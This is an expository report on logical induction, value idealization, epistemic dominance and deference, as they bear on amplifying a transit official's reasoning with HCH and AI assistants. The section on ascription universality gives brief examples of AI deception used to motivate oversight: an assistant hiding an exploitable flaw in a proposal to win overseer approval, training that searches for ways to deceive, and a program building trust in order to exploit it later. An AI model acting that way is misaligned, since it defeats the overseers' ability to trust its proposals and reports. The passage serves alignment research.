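A person's contribution can matter after a very long time only if different logical inductors can reach different conclusions. Their probabilities always converge to 1 on claims that the theory proves and to 0 on claims that it refutes, but they can differ greatly on claims that it leaves open. Given any finite set of open alternatives, exactly one of which must be true, the construction with the official's trader can produce a logical inductor whose limiting probabilities are any chosen positive fractions that add up to 1. Two officials who assign probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% to the same open claim could each have a logical inductor whose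 probability for that claim converges to their own.

Two logical inductors can also differ every day about claims on which they will eventually agree. *the set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example that uses a new sentence each day about one market's own prices. The sentence φₙ means "the first market's price for this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". As n grows, the first market's price for φₙ on day n approaches 50 cents, and whether φₙ is true depends on small deviations that traders with limited time can't predict. The second market includes slower traders with enough time to calculate the first market's price exactly, so its price for φₙ on day n approaches $1 when the sentence is true and zero when it is false.

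Averaging the two markets gives a price of about 75 cents when φₙ is true and about 25 cents when it is false. A trader can tell from the price whether φₙ is true, and so gain about 25 cents a share by buying at 75 cents and selling at 25 cents. The average is therefore not a logical inductor, although both of the original markets are. If two models of the official seemed equally plausible, and each led to a different logical inductor, one could not handle the doubt by simply averaging their prices.

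Sam Eisenstat, in *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, asked whether averaging at least works for the limits. In general it doesn't. Every logical inductor is computable, so there are only as many as there are programs, a countable infinity. But there are uncountably many ways to weight two different limits, because the weight can be any real number between 0 and 1. Most mixtures are therefore not the limit of any logical inductor. The reply to Eisenstat left open whether a mixture is such a limit when its weights are simple fractions or other computable numbers, which are the only weights anyone would use.

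Appel's *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that an amplified official defined as the limit of a single logical inductor, meaning the beliefs that would remain after thinking forever, would not itself meet the logical induction criterion. In an endless series of open yes-or-no questions, the first has 2 possible answers, the first two have 4 combinations of answers, and the first m have 2ᵐ. The prices of the 2ᵐ combinations add up to $1, so at least one costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars.

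Each day, a trader sells the previous day's shares and spends $1 on a different combination, eventually reaching every one. Because the prices never change, each sale returns the dollar it spent, and the trader never risks more than $1. When it reaches a combination that costs a thousandth of a dollar, it holds 1,000 shares, which would be worth $1,000 if that combination were true. Later it finds combinations that cost a millionth of a dollar. Its plausible gains have no upper bound, so it exploits any set of prices that never changes, including a logical inductor's own limit.

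The post treats this as evidence that the criterion is too strict, since it restricts how prices approach their limit as well as the limit itself. In any single world, the trader is usually down by $1 and only occasionally has a huge paper gain. The infinite series of answers that would make it rich also has no finite description. One suggested fix is to ignore traders that win only in worlds with a total probability of zero. Another is to require that a trader's worth grow steadily towards infinity, but a reply sketches a different trader that would exploit constant prices even then.

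Unpublished work credited mostly to Eisenstat gives a weaker criterion that does allow constant prices. But apparently any pricing method that meets the weaker criterion for every possible deductive process also meets the original one, so the weaker criterion would help only methods tailored to one particular deductive process.

Appel's result creates a problem for the definition, because the standard meant to justify each stage of the official's thinking does not justify the limiting beliefs that the thinking leads to. The result is not a strong reason to distrust those beliefs, since the trader's gains depend on such peculiar worlds.

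### What one would have to assume about human belief

These methods all require the official's beliefs in a form the market can use, except those that treat the official as a mechanism or as evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining the reasoner as a person with a large spreadsheet, in which each row is a sentence and each column is a day. The person fills in one column of probabilities a day. Describing an actual human this way requires three assumptions.

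The person's beliefs must be about sentences in a formal language. Almost anything can serve as a basic claim, so "the city will be better off with trams" could be one. But unless someone specifies what would prove or refute it, bets on it are never settled, and the market can do little except keep its probability consistent with those of other claims.

The person must also have a probability for each relevant sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues ask for written beliefs in order to separate what a reasoner already knows from what the reasoner could work out. Their example is whether the sum of a long row of ones is even. Most people have to count before they can answer, and by then they have done some of the thinking that the amplification was meant to do. The published algorithm also gives a probability of zero to any sentence missing from the day's list, so an official who had never heard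 of a signalling fault would be recorded as certain that it could not happen.

People's probabilities are inconsistent. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about an outspoken woman who cared deeply about social justice. Most judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. But this doesn't disqualify people, because a logical inductor can make the same mistake on any particular day, as the prices of 1 cent and 12 cents show. It only has to stop making mistakes that an efficient trader could profit from without limit.

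The third assumption, that the person has a rule for revising beliefs that would go on correcting such mistakes forever, therefore matters most. Nobody can observe whether a human has such a rule, because a lifetime of beliefs fills only a finite number of columns and, by closure under finite perturbations, these neither meet the criterion nor violate it. The assumption is about how the person would revise their beliefs if they kept going beyond their actual lifetime.

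What is known about human reasoning suggests that any such rule would be very different from the published algorithm. People invent theories, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, whereas a logical inductor finds new patterns by trying every program in turn. For example, astronomers knew long before Einstein that Newton's equations did not fully account for Mercury's orbit, and general relativity gained credibility by explaining the discrepancy.

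People can also reason sensibly about impossible situations. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. No theorem guarantees that a logical inductor gives reasonable answers to such questions. Replacing the official's way of thinking with the published algorithm might therefore remove abilities the official already has.

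Demski suggested assuming that human deliberation eventually notices and corrects any set of losing bets that an efficient program could find against the person's HCH. This assumption would leave the official's own way of thinking in place. It is a much better starting point than assuming that people already have consistent probabilities, because it concerns how they respond to their mistakes. But it is impossible to test, because "eventually" sets no time limit.

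A testable version would need a deadline. For example, experimenters could offer people a series of related bets that together guarantee a $1 loss, show them the loss each time, and count the rounds before they refuse. People would also have to refuse new bets that exploit the same error in a different form, since they might otherwise have learned only to avoid the experimenter. There seems to be no experiment of this kind on probabilities for unproved claims. Even a good result would cover only the errors that the experimenters knew how to exploit, while the theorems assume that the person corrects every error an efficient program could find.

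## Whether values can be amplified in the way beliefs can

Repeatedly accepting bets that are certain to lose is a mistake by anyone's standard. It is harder to say what would count as a mistake in judging whether a faster train service is worth a slightly higher risk of accidents, but the transit official needs help with such judgments too. Logical induction improves probabilities because proofs eventually settle many of its bets. It is not obvious what event would settle a bet on "the faster service is better".

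### When a computation defines what is good

Suppose a program scores every transit design between 0 and 1, and the official's utility for a design is defined as the program's output. The score is then a logically uncertain variable, and the market's expected value for it converges to the program's actual output, as it would for any other long calculation.

This could be very useful if the program takes longer to run than anyone can wait. But the definition alone determines what counts as good. The market would predict the output of the 2012 deliberation, a tree of copies or Ku's MetaEthical.AI, whether or not the official had any reason to care about that output.

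Even an exact definition may not be enough to settle the bets. Suppose the tram's utility is defined as 0 if a simulated official who deliberates forever ever rejects trams, and 1 otherwise, so that exactly one value is correct. If the official ever rejects trams, running the simulation long enough will prove it, but if the official never does, there may be no proof of that. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the market's expected value still converges in this case, but to an average over every possibility the theory leaves open. One logical inductor could converge to 0.7 and another to 0.4, even though the true value is 1.

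### When nothing settles the bet

Suppose that "better" is a word in the formal language and no axiom defines it. Let μ be the sentence "saving every passenger ten minutes a day is better than preventing one death a year", and suppose the theory neither proves nor refutes it. A trader who thinks μ is priced far too low can buy a share every day. But there is always a plausible world in which μ is false and all those shares are worthless, so the trader's possible losses grow without limit. By definition, a trader with unlimited possible losses does not exploit the market, so the price can stay where it is.

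Non-dogmatism rules out only limiting probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. A related theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call Occam bounds, is a little more specific. Let κ(μ) be roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints μ. Every logical inductor has a positive constant C, the same for all sentences, such that

C × 2^(−κ(μ)) ≤ P∞(μ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(μ)).

If κ(μ) is 30, the limiting probability must stay at least about C billionths away from 0 and from 1. This margin depends on how briefly the sentence can be written, not on who believes it or why. Without axioms about value, the theorem requires more doubt about a short moral claim, such as "torturing people for fun is wrong", than about a long one.

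Two inductors can therefore disagree about μ. Suppose only two traders deal in it. At price p, one orders 0.8 − p shares and the other orders 0.2 − p. The published algorithm gives each trader twice the weight of the next one on its list. If the more optimistic trader comes just before the other, their orders balance when

2 × (0.8 − p) + (0.2 − p) = 0,

which gives a price of 60 cents. If the two swap places, the price is 40 cents. The difference comes entirely from the order in which somebody numbered the programs.

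These prices last only as long as both traders' budgets do, but the previous section's trader, which has no budget limit, can make such a disagreement permanent. Neither inductor's probability would reflect the official's view unless someone had put it in by hand.

The same applies to whole moral outlooks. Suppose a program can produce an endless list of verdicts that are consistent with each other and with the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting probability of the first n verdicts all being true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. A logical inductor with no axioms about value therefore never rules out a list that always ranks the design with fewer injuries higher, or one that always ranks it lower.

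Logical induction can still make values more consistent. Suppose the theory includes axioms that make "better than" a proper ordering, and the official prefers the tram to the bus, the bus to the metro and the metro to the tram. At most two of these claims can be true, so a market that kept pricing each at 80 cents would be exploitable. The three prices must eventually add up to no more than about $2. This breaks the circle but does not determine which preference the official should give up.

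One could also add the official's moral principles to the theory as axioms. Bets on what follows from them would then be settled like any others, and the inductor might find consequences that the official had never considered. But people's principles conflict. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes someone who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, thinks it is permissible to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and sees no morally relevant difference between the cases. If all three views are axioms, the theory contradicts itself and any prices meet the criterion. Somebody has to decide which view to drop before the inductor can start, which is the decision the person wanted help with.

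### Expectations without a utility function

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, proposes a picture of preferences that makes them look more like a logical inductor's beliefs. He argues against the idea that a rational agent has a computable function that scores complete physical descriptions of the world. To value beauty or consciousness, such a function would have to detect them in a description of quarks. He finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

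His alternative starts from a theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker that attaches values directly to events, such as "the city builds the tram", so nobody has to evaluate a complete world. The values only have to be consistent with each other. For example, if the tram has a 60% chance of opening on time, and the official values an on-time tram at 90 and a late one at 40, the value of building the tram must be 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70.

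An agent of this kind can sometimes revise its values step by step even though no program could compute the function behind them. In Demski's example, pressing a button is worth 10, whichever day it happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute the score from an endless record of days, because a record that shows no press so far may show one later. But suppose, for illustration, that the agent starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press, ¼ that it will press on day 1, ⅛ on day 2, and so on. The expected value is 0 at first. After one day without a press, the chance that it ever presses drops to ⅓ and the expected value to about −3.3. After two days, they drop to ⅕ and −6.

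In a critical review posted under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, one commenter doubted that the calculation is often this easy. Suppose someone picks a program at random and presses the button on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this day by day, but no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed, which is called Chaitin's constant. The commenter thought Demski had not shown that logical induction overcomes such problems.

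Demski's logical-induction version replaces the utility function with a logically uncertain variable and lets the agent revise its expectations in any way that is not too easy to exploit. This would suit an amplified human well, because there would be no hidden utility function to extract from the official's brain. Amplification would mean starting from the official's own expectations and revising them further.

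However, as Demski acknowledged, an agent like this could put off pressing the button forever if delay had some benefit, always believing that it would press later. Nothing guarantees that its beliefs about such uncomputable questions become correct. The moral sentence μ poses a harder problem than the button, because nobody has said what would make it true. Checking for exploitability can reveal a conflict among the official's expectations, but not an error they all share. Demski regarded endless delay as a possible alignment problem and wanted a way to give the system feedback that would prevent it.

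### Feedback without a final authority

He developed an approach to feedback later in 2020, in *Learning Normativity*. His main example is how children learn a language. They hear plenty of mistakes, adults sometimes correct them wrongly, and no grammar book covers every case. Nearly all of them still learn to tell correct speech from incorrect, and some end up speaking better than their teachers. If values are similar, a person's actions, stated rules and judgments are all evidence about what is right, but none of them is final, whereas a deductive process never withdraws a theorem.

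Demski wants a system that can reinterpret what people tell it. It might learn, for example, that someone's feedback is less reliable just before lunch. The rule for interpreting feedback could also be wrong, so people need to be able to correct that rule, the rule for correcting it, and so on, with no level beyond correction. They should also be able to object to how the system reached an answer, even when they can't fault the answer itself.

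His first model uses quantilizers. A quantilizer takes options from a source that rarely produces catastrophic ones, ranks them with a scoring rule, and picks one at random from the top few per cent. If one option in 10,000 is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, the chance of a catastrophe is at most 0.0001 / 0.01, or 1%. A quantilizer relies less on the scoring rule being right than a method that always picks the highest-scoring option.

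In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a revision from December 2020, the quantilizer chooses among entire question-answering systems. People provide the first source of options and the first scoring rule. The chosen systems then provide both for the next round, and the process repeats until another round changes nothing. Human feedback is taken literally in the first round, but systems in later rounds can interpret what people meant by it.

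Demski modelled recursive quantilization closely on HCH and iterated amplification. The main difference is that iterated amplification has a human decide at every stage how to use the assistant, whereas recursive quantilization can also change the method of deliberation. In the comments on *Learning Normativity*, he grants that HCH is a reasonable notion of amplification but objects that someone who noticed a systematic flaw in its reasoning would have no systematic way to correct it. A commenter replied that a deep enough tree of people could itself consider how to reason properly. That might work for flaws the copies can notice, but they all have the same blind spots. If people regarded HCH as the ideal way to reason, recursive quantilization should end up approximating it.

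A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter* asked how accepting feedback at very high levels would help if humans never gave any there. Demski answered that the system should generalize from the levels where humans do give feedback. For example, a lesson about not manipulating people applies at every level.

Demski also came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. Each round adds a risk of catastrophe, and if that risk is 1% and independent each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 rounds is about 63%. He also expected many value systems to be equally consistent, and each would keep reproducing itself once the process strayed into it. He saw no guarantee that the system would avoid Dutch books from one round to the next. Recursive quantilization can therefore incorporate human judgments about value, but it loses the protection against exploitation that made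 logical induction attractive.

### Which idealized self

The existence of many consistent value systems is a problem for idealization as well as for quantilizers. Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of that person would value it. If people had a utility function stored in the brain, idealizing them would be simple, since one could improve everything else and leave the function alone, but one could also just read the function directly. Real people have conflicting desires and habits, and the idealization is supposed to turn these into definite values, so one cannot test it by checking whether it preserved the person's true values.

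Idealized beliefs can be checked against independent facts. If an idealized judge of the time says it is noon when it is three o'clock, something was wrong with the idealization. On the view that Carlsmith examines, there is no independent fact about value that could expose a faulty idealization of someone's values in the same way.

Giving the idealized person all the relevant information leaves open which changes in their values count as improvements. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. To an altruist who learns that it would have this effect on them too, reading it looks like brainwashing, but afterwards it would seem like an insight. The order of experiences could also matter. A simulated official who began with accident reports might reach different final values from one who began by talking to commuters,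 even if both eventually learned everything.

The official's own attitudes could determine the procedure. Ku's definition does something like this by correcting preferences with the person's higher-order standards. Carlsmith asks why a desire about one's desires should automatically outrank the others. People can also be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else, and treating their present views on reflection as final would imply that those views can't be mistaken.

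Letting the idealized official choose the procedure is circular, and far too many procedures would pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, because it led them to pursue paperclips.

Carlsmith also finds every stopping point arbitrary. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and another ten check each step, one can always ask why there weren't a hundred copies. The same question applies to the depth of an HCH tree. A valid proof stays valid however many people check it, but without an independent standard for values, each additional group of checkers might overturn the last one's verdict.

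### Convergence, small steps and choice

The choice of procedure would not matter if all the sensible ones led to roughly the same conclusions. This is possible, but the theory of logical induction doesn't support it, because logical inductors have to agree in the limit only about statements their theory proves or disproves. Nobody has been able to test whether human reflection converges. In the comments on his essay, Carlsmith guesses that a person's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where the person started.

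Partial agreement might be enough for some purposes. Carlsmith observes that hardly any of his possible idealized selves would want to devote everything to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake by almost any of their standards. An amplified official could likewise consist of many idealized versions of the official, and the city could rely on them only where they agreed. They would probably all reject a design that killed hundreds of people for no benefit, but they might well disagree about μ, which would then remain unsettled.

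A commenter on *On the limits of idealized values* defends idealization by small steps. A person starts with changes that are easy to endorse, such as removing urgent dangers, and the slightly improved person then chooses the next change. The chain of delegation in Christiano's 2021 report works similarly. Idealizing in small steps answers the paperclip objection fairly well, because an ordinary person has to approve the first step and would not approve brainwashing. But the commenter concedes that even simple early steps involve value judgments and can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Carlsmith accepts the method as a reasonable heuristic, but he and the commenter agree that it fails as a definition of what is good.

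Another commenter suggests treating idealization as a placeholder. Before people had good theories of mathematics, they might sensibly have said that they should believe whatever idealized versions of themselves would believe about it. Better accounts came later, and the same could happen with morality. Carlsmith once thought along similar lines but now doubts that "just do your idealization procedure" describes anything definite.

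Carlsmith's own answer gives the person's choice a larger role. He describes a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self and the procedure that produced it, even if every procedure led to such a self. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing, and their idealized selves are advisers with no final authority.

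If that is right, amplification can inform the official's values but cannot settle them in advance. This matters little for a system that gives advice, because the official still makes the decision, but it is a serious problem for indirect normativity, in which an AI adopts the idealization's output as its goal and the actual person may never be able to reject it.

### Standards in place of preferences

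Even with an agreed procedure, a single scale of value might be the wrong thing to look for. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and some of those values may have no common measure. Suppose the official can't decide between a tram line that requires demolishing an old market hall and a bus route that spares it. If the two were exactly equal in value, a one-dollar discount on the tram would make it the better option. If the official is still undecided after the discount, giving each option a single number can't represent the official's view.

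A logical inductor that estimated a utility for each option would still rank them, because its expected values are always single numbers. On μ, it would replace the official's indecision with a verdict that depended on how the inductor was built. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends representations that preserve such gaps, such as a range of values for each option or a separate score for each kind of value. It also argues that a rational agent does not need a complete ranking. For example, an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down.

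The paper then proposes that an AI system should instead be aligned with standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. An AI advising the transit official would have to report costs honestly and point out dangers, and it could do both without knowing how the official would ultimately weigh minutes against lives. The arguments for this are brief because the paper covers a very wide range of topics and is framed as a research agenda.

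The proposal avoids much of the difficulty for an adviser, since it no longer needs the official's final values. But the negotiators will not foresee everything their standards imply. If the AI meets a case that the standards don't clearly cover, and nobody has time to reopen the negotiations, it may have to estimate what the negotiators would have agreed to after thinking longer.

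## Whether the person has reason to trust the amplified version

An official who asks an amplified version of themselves whether a safety report is accurate usually can't check the answer. Under the self-trust theorem, a logical inductor has grounds for accepting such answers from its later self. But the official may have to choose between two other sources, such as HCH and a trained AI that could have information HCH lacks, and Christiano proposed a condition for that case.

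### Epistemic dominance

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) compares two sets of beliefs, with expectations E¹ and E², from the viewpoint of an observer whose own expectations are E. The first set dominates the second for this observer if, for every quantity X with a bounded range and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets,

E[X | Φ] = E[E¹(X) | Φ].

Let X be 1 if the contractor's safety report is accurate and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the official learns that A estimates X at about 0.7 and B estimates it at about 0.4. If A's beliefs dominate B's, the official adopts 0.7 rather than averaging the two estimates, because A has already taken into account anything useful that B knows. If the official instead learns only that A's estimate is higher than B's, and thinks A's estimate is then equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, the official must estimate X at 0.75.

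A suitable fact is simple to define and leaves a margin of error around any estimates it mentions, so the official learns "about 0.7" rather than "exactly 0.7". Like the gradual threshold in the self-trust theorem, the margin is meant to avoid paradoxes, though Christiano isn't certain that it avoids all of them.

The condition depends on an observer because a requirement that A be closer to the truth than B about everything would be impossible to meet. Suppose A differs from B only in having learned, correctly, that the contractor finished most earlier projects late. A then gives an on-time opening a probability of 0.3, while B gives it 0.6. If this project does open on time, A's estimate was worse than B's, even though A was better informed.

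Dominance also depends on how a reasoner reaches its beliefs. Two programs may output the same estimate, one because it did a long calculation and the other because somebody typed the number in. The official can reasonably trust only the program that did the calculation.

### How dominance differs from self-trust

Self-trust relates one reasoner's beliefs at two times, while dominance relates an observer to two other sets of beliefs. Every logical inductor provably has self-trust, but the guarantee holds only in the limit. Dominance has to be shown in each case, and it has to hold at the moment the observer relies on it.

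The logical induction paper also proves a version of self-trust for expected values. Take a variable X and a weight w between 0 and 1 that depends continuously, by an efficient rule, on the market's prices up to a later day. In the limit, today's expectation of w times X equals today's expectation of w times the later estimate of X. The weight corresponds to Christiano's Φ, and it can depend on today's prices as well as later ones. By its present estimates, a logical inductor's later beliefs therefore come to dominate its present ones, in roughly Christiano's sense. The theorem applies only to the inductor's own beliefs.

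### Ascription universality

To apply dominance to HCH and an AI, one has to say what each believes. Christiano determines what HCH believes by asking it. This would not work for an AI that lies or cannot express what it knows, so he allows every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a computation. For example, if a program outputs 1 when given 113,327 and would have output 0 if the number were composite, one can say it knows that 113,327 is prime. If one assumes that a chess program is trying to win, one can infer that it considers a pawn worth three moves. One could infer different beliefs by assuming that it is trying to play like a human.

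No fixed reasoner can dominate every computation, because some computations will always be more sophisticated than it is. Christiano therefore considers a family of reasoners, A[C], in which each reasoner grows with the computation C that it has to understand. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C] dominates the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C. In an idealized version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, while in a practical version it can also inspect C, for example by reading a transcript of C's calculations.

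Ideally, A[C] would need only slightly more resources than C. Christiano hopes that max-HCH, the version in which an optimizer looks for answers a human will rate highly, can dominate a smaller copy of itself when its budget is a constant factor larger. If the factor were 2, max-HCH would need a budget of 1,562 calls to be sure of understanding anything it did with 781 calls.

### Why iterated amplification may depend on it

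Christiano believes that whether iterated amplification is aligned largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal. Suppose an assistant in training proposes a signalling computer with a hidden flaw that lets an attacker take control. An overseer who misses the flaw may score the proposal at 0.9 and an honest alternative at 0.6, so training rewards the dangerous proposal. If the overseer's beliefs dominate the assistant's, the overseer knows about any flaw that the assistant knows how to exploit, and can give the proposal a low score. An official who trusts the overseer's estimates over both the assistant's and their own will then expect the higher-scoring proposal to be better.

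The overseer has to understand the training process as well as the finished assistant. Training could search for ways to deceive people and store the results in something like a table of responses. It might be unreasonable to say the table has a plan, even though the process that filled it did.

Christiano also suggested having HCH examine its own work, which would help with false but persuasive messages that spread through the tree. A larger HCH would check the transcript behind each answer three times and go by the majority. Suppose one computation in a million goes wrong, and each check, being ten times larger, goes wrong ten times as often, or once in 100,000. If the checks fail independently, at least two of the three fail about three times in ten billion. But the checks may well fail together, as in any vote among copies of one person.

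Few researchers have since tried to complete the definition. Christiano's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge addresses the same concern more directly.

### Computations that are hard to understand

In all of Christiano's main examples, a computation searches for a program f that correctly answers a set of old questions, then uses f to answer new ones. The correct old answers give people a reason to believe f's new ones, so a universal reasoner has to learn whatever f has learned. How hard this is depends on how f works.

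In the easiest case, f makes deductions from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can follow the same deductions and check how well the rules explain the old answers. Suppose a rule starts with a probability of one in a thousand and then correctly predicts twenty yes-or-no answers. Guessing would get all twenty right about one time in a million, so the odds in favour of the rule become about a thousand to one. HCH can then apply the rule to new questions itself.

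A physical simulation is a harder case. If f simulates a station fire atom by atom, one can reasonably say it knows whether the passengers escape, but nothing in it is labelled "passenger". HCH has to find a translation between arrangements of atoms and facts about people, and check whether the translation explains what HCH already knows. Christiano hopes that finding the translation is not much harder than finding the simulation was, since a simulation that predicts facts about people must already encode part of the translation.

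His third example is a style of reasoning that no human uses. To forecast whether the stock market will rise, f finds the table of numbers with the largest determinant among those that satisfy certain constraints, and outputs the number in its top left corner. If the fifth row stands for "interest rates will rise", the fifth number on the diagonal is the probability of that event, but nobody has labelled the rows.

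HCH could learn from experience that the corner number is a good forecast. To dominate f, it would also have to work out what the other rows mean and whether to believe them. Christiano hopes that the right labels would explain both why the constraints match known facts about the world and why the forecasts succeed. A careful reasoner would then prefer those labels to separate explanations of each. He considers this speculative and has no formal theory of reasoning that covers the case.

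He is less worried about a program that designs a better program than about opaque methods that simply work. People would trust the better program because they trust its designer's reasons, and a reasoner that understands the designer also understands those reasons.

A program could also build a good record to earn trust and exploit it later, like a hostile trader in a logical inductor. HCH could not detect this from the record alone, so it would have to understand the program's aims.

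### Whose viewpoint, and which beliefs

Dominance requires A to know everything the observer knows. A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* pointed out that dominance fails if the observer has thought of a random number. The commenter suggested a weaker requirement, that once the observer knows A's estimate of X, no further fact about A or B should change the observer's mind about X.

Christiano's answer amounts to a case in which the official knows that the city has chosen the tram, but A doesn't. A knows that the tram costs $400 million and the bus $200 million. Asked for the cost of the chosen design, A thinks each choice equally likely and says $300 million. If the official then learns A's estimate for the tram alone, the official changes their answer to $400 million. So A violates the weaker condition as well, because A doesn't know one simple fact.

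This matters less for an amplified human than for most other systems, because the natural observer is the person, whose copies share the same knowledge. It matters more if somebody restricts what the copies can read. Christiano thinks restrictions are necessary because a large tree produces arbitrary inputs, some of which would make people behave badly. But an official who can see only two sentences at a time may lose knowledge that depends on seeing more, such as how to recognize a dangerous junction on a full map. If so, the restricted tree no longer dominates from the official's own viewpoint.

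One could instead judge the restricted tree from the viewpoint of someone who also lacks that knowledge. The commenter saw no reason to rely on a viewpoint known to be worse than one's own. Christiano replied that it is fairly good news if someone ignorant of chemistry would expect an AI to be safe, although the AI might still cause a disaster that any chemist would have predicted. He considers the definition's dependence on an observer a defect and would like to replace it with an account of justified belief. Philosophers have long sought such an account but haven't found one precise enough for his purpose.

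The word "reasonable" is the least precise part of the definition. Armstrong objected that inferring beliefs from behaviour has the same problem as inferring preferences from it, because the interpreter has to supply the assumptions. Christiano answers that he never has to pick the right interpretation, since A must compete with all of them. An interpreter who credits an adding machine with beliefs about God does not make A's task harder, because nothing the machine does would make those beliefs accurate. This is a good answer for silly interpretations, but it does not help with an interpretation that does the computation itself, such as one that finds the digits of pi in someone's neurons. Christiano excludes such interpretations by giving examples rather than a rule.

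A gullible observer creates a different problem. If the official would believe any confident answer from HCH, HCH can satisfy the equation for the official without deserving any trust.

### Deferring opinions and deferring decisions

Philosophers have studied a similar question about experts. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) looks for a principle for how a person's opinions should depend on an expert's. The best-known principle, Reflection, requires someone who learns all the expert's probabilities to adopt them.

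Suppose the official thinks the tram and the bus are equally likely to be cheaper, and knows that the amplified official will give the tram 90% if the tram is cheaper and the bus 80% if the bus is. If the official then hears "90% for the tram", they can conclude that the tram is certainly cheaper, but Reflection would require them to stop at 90%. The conflict arises because the amplified official is unsure of its own probabilities. If it were sure of them, it could draw the same conclusion. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert modest. Any realistic amplified human would probably be modest, since nobody has a complete list of their own probabilities.

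New Reflection, a common repair, is too weak. It requires the person to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning its own probabilities. Suppose long deliberation reliably misleads the official, so that the amplified version gives 80% to whichever design is *not* cheaper. If it learned its own probabilities, it could work out which design is cheaper, and the official would agree with it. The official therefore counts as deferring to the amplified version under New Reflection, even though the amplified version always favors the wrong design.

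Dorst and colleagues propose a principle between these two, which they call Total Trust. Let π be the person's probabilities and E(X) the expert's estimate, whatever it turns out to be. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

A person who defers to an expert must have an estimate of at least t after learning that the expert's estimate is at least t. This allows an official to go from 50% to certainty on hearing an estimate of 90%, but not to defer to a misleading amplified version. The self-trust theorem for logical induction has almost the same form, but its threshold is gradual and it holds only in the limit.

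The main theorem is that Total Trust holds exactly when the person would prefer to let the expert make every decision. The principle has to cover all quantities, because a version restricted to yes-or-no claims would fail to rule out some bad decisions. In one example, to which this report has added the ridership levels, the person thinks ridership has a 17% chance of being high, 56% of being medium and 27% of being low. A bet wins $29 if ridership is high, loses $3 if it is medium and loses $13 if it is low. The person trusts the expert on every yes-or-no claim, even conditional on other claims. Yet the expert is certain to take the bet, which by the person's probabilities loses 26 cents on average.

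This theorem assumes that the person and the expert want the same things. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, drop that assumption and ask when to delegate to an AI. They find that being willing to delegate every decision requires nearly perfect agreement on values. More precisely, the person would have to come to share the AI's preferences on learning its beliefs and values. If idealization changes what the official cares about, the official has no reason to delegate every decision to the idealized version.

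Limited delegation requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues describe someone who thinks rain is 50% likely and can consult an agent that says 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. If the person is offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at an unknown price, they do at least as well by letting the agent decide whether to buy it. Yet at a price of 90 cents, someone who had heard the agent say 60% would know it was going to rain and want the ticket, while the agent would refuse it. *Local Trust* gives a similar case with an overconfident forecaster. An official could likewise rely on an amplified version for ridership forecasts without trusting it about what a life is worth.

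### Whether a person who repairs losing bets must trust HCH

Demski assumed that human deliberation eventually repairs any Dutch book an efficient program could find against the person's HCH, and he hoped this would guarantee something like self-trust. Dorst and colleagues give a reason for optimism by proving that whenever someone's present beliefs fail to defer to their later ones, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book from one set of bets offered now and another offered later.

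The official who expects to be misled shows how this works. Today the official gives a 50% chance to the later probability for the tram being 80%, and is sure that the tram is not cheaper in that case. A bookmaker proceeds as follows:

1. Today, the bookmaker sells the official a ticket that pays 80 cents if the later probability for the tram is 80%. The official considers 40 cents a fair price.
2. The bookmaker also takes from the official, for nothing, a ticket that pays $1 if the later probability is 80% and the tram is cheaper. The official thinks this ticket is worthless.
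3. If the later probability is 80%, the official collects 80 cents on the ticket from the first step. But the amplified official now values the $1 ticket at 80 cents and buys it back for that price, so the 40 cents are gone.
4. If the later probability is 20%, both tickets are worthless, and the 40 cents are gone again.

A proof that trust follows from Demski's assumption would generalize this example, but it would need several things that HCH does not yet have. One is a sequence of amplified officials. HCH amplifies a person at one moment, so "eventually" has no meaning until someone defines the person on day n, with everything learned by then, and that person's HCH. HCH would also have to give probabilities for claims about its own later answers and accept bets on those claims.

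The assumption itself has to limit each bettor's total winnings. Otherwise, an official could correct the mistake about the tram, lose 40 cents the same way on the bus, correct that too, and continue forever. The official would repair each Dutch book, but the bettor's profits would have no limit. If every efficient bettor can win only a finite amount, the official's distrust can't keep exceeding any fixed margin forever, because some bettor would profit each time it did. This would give trust in the limit, as with a logical inductor, again with no bound on how long it takes. Neither Demski nor anyone else appears to have published a proof along these lines.

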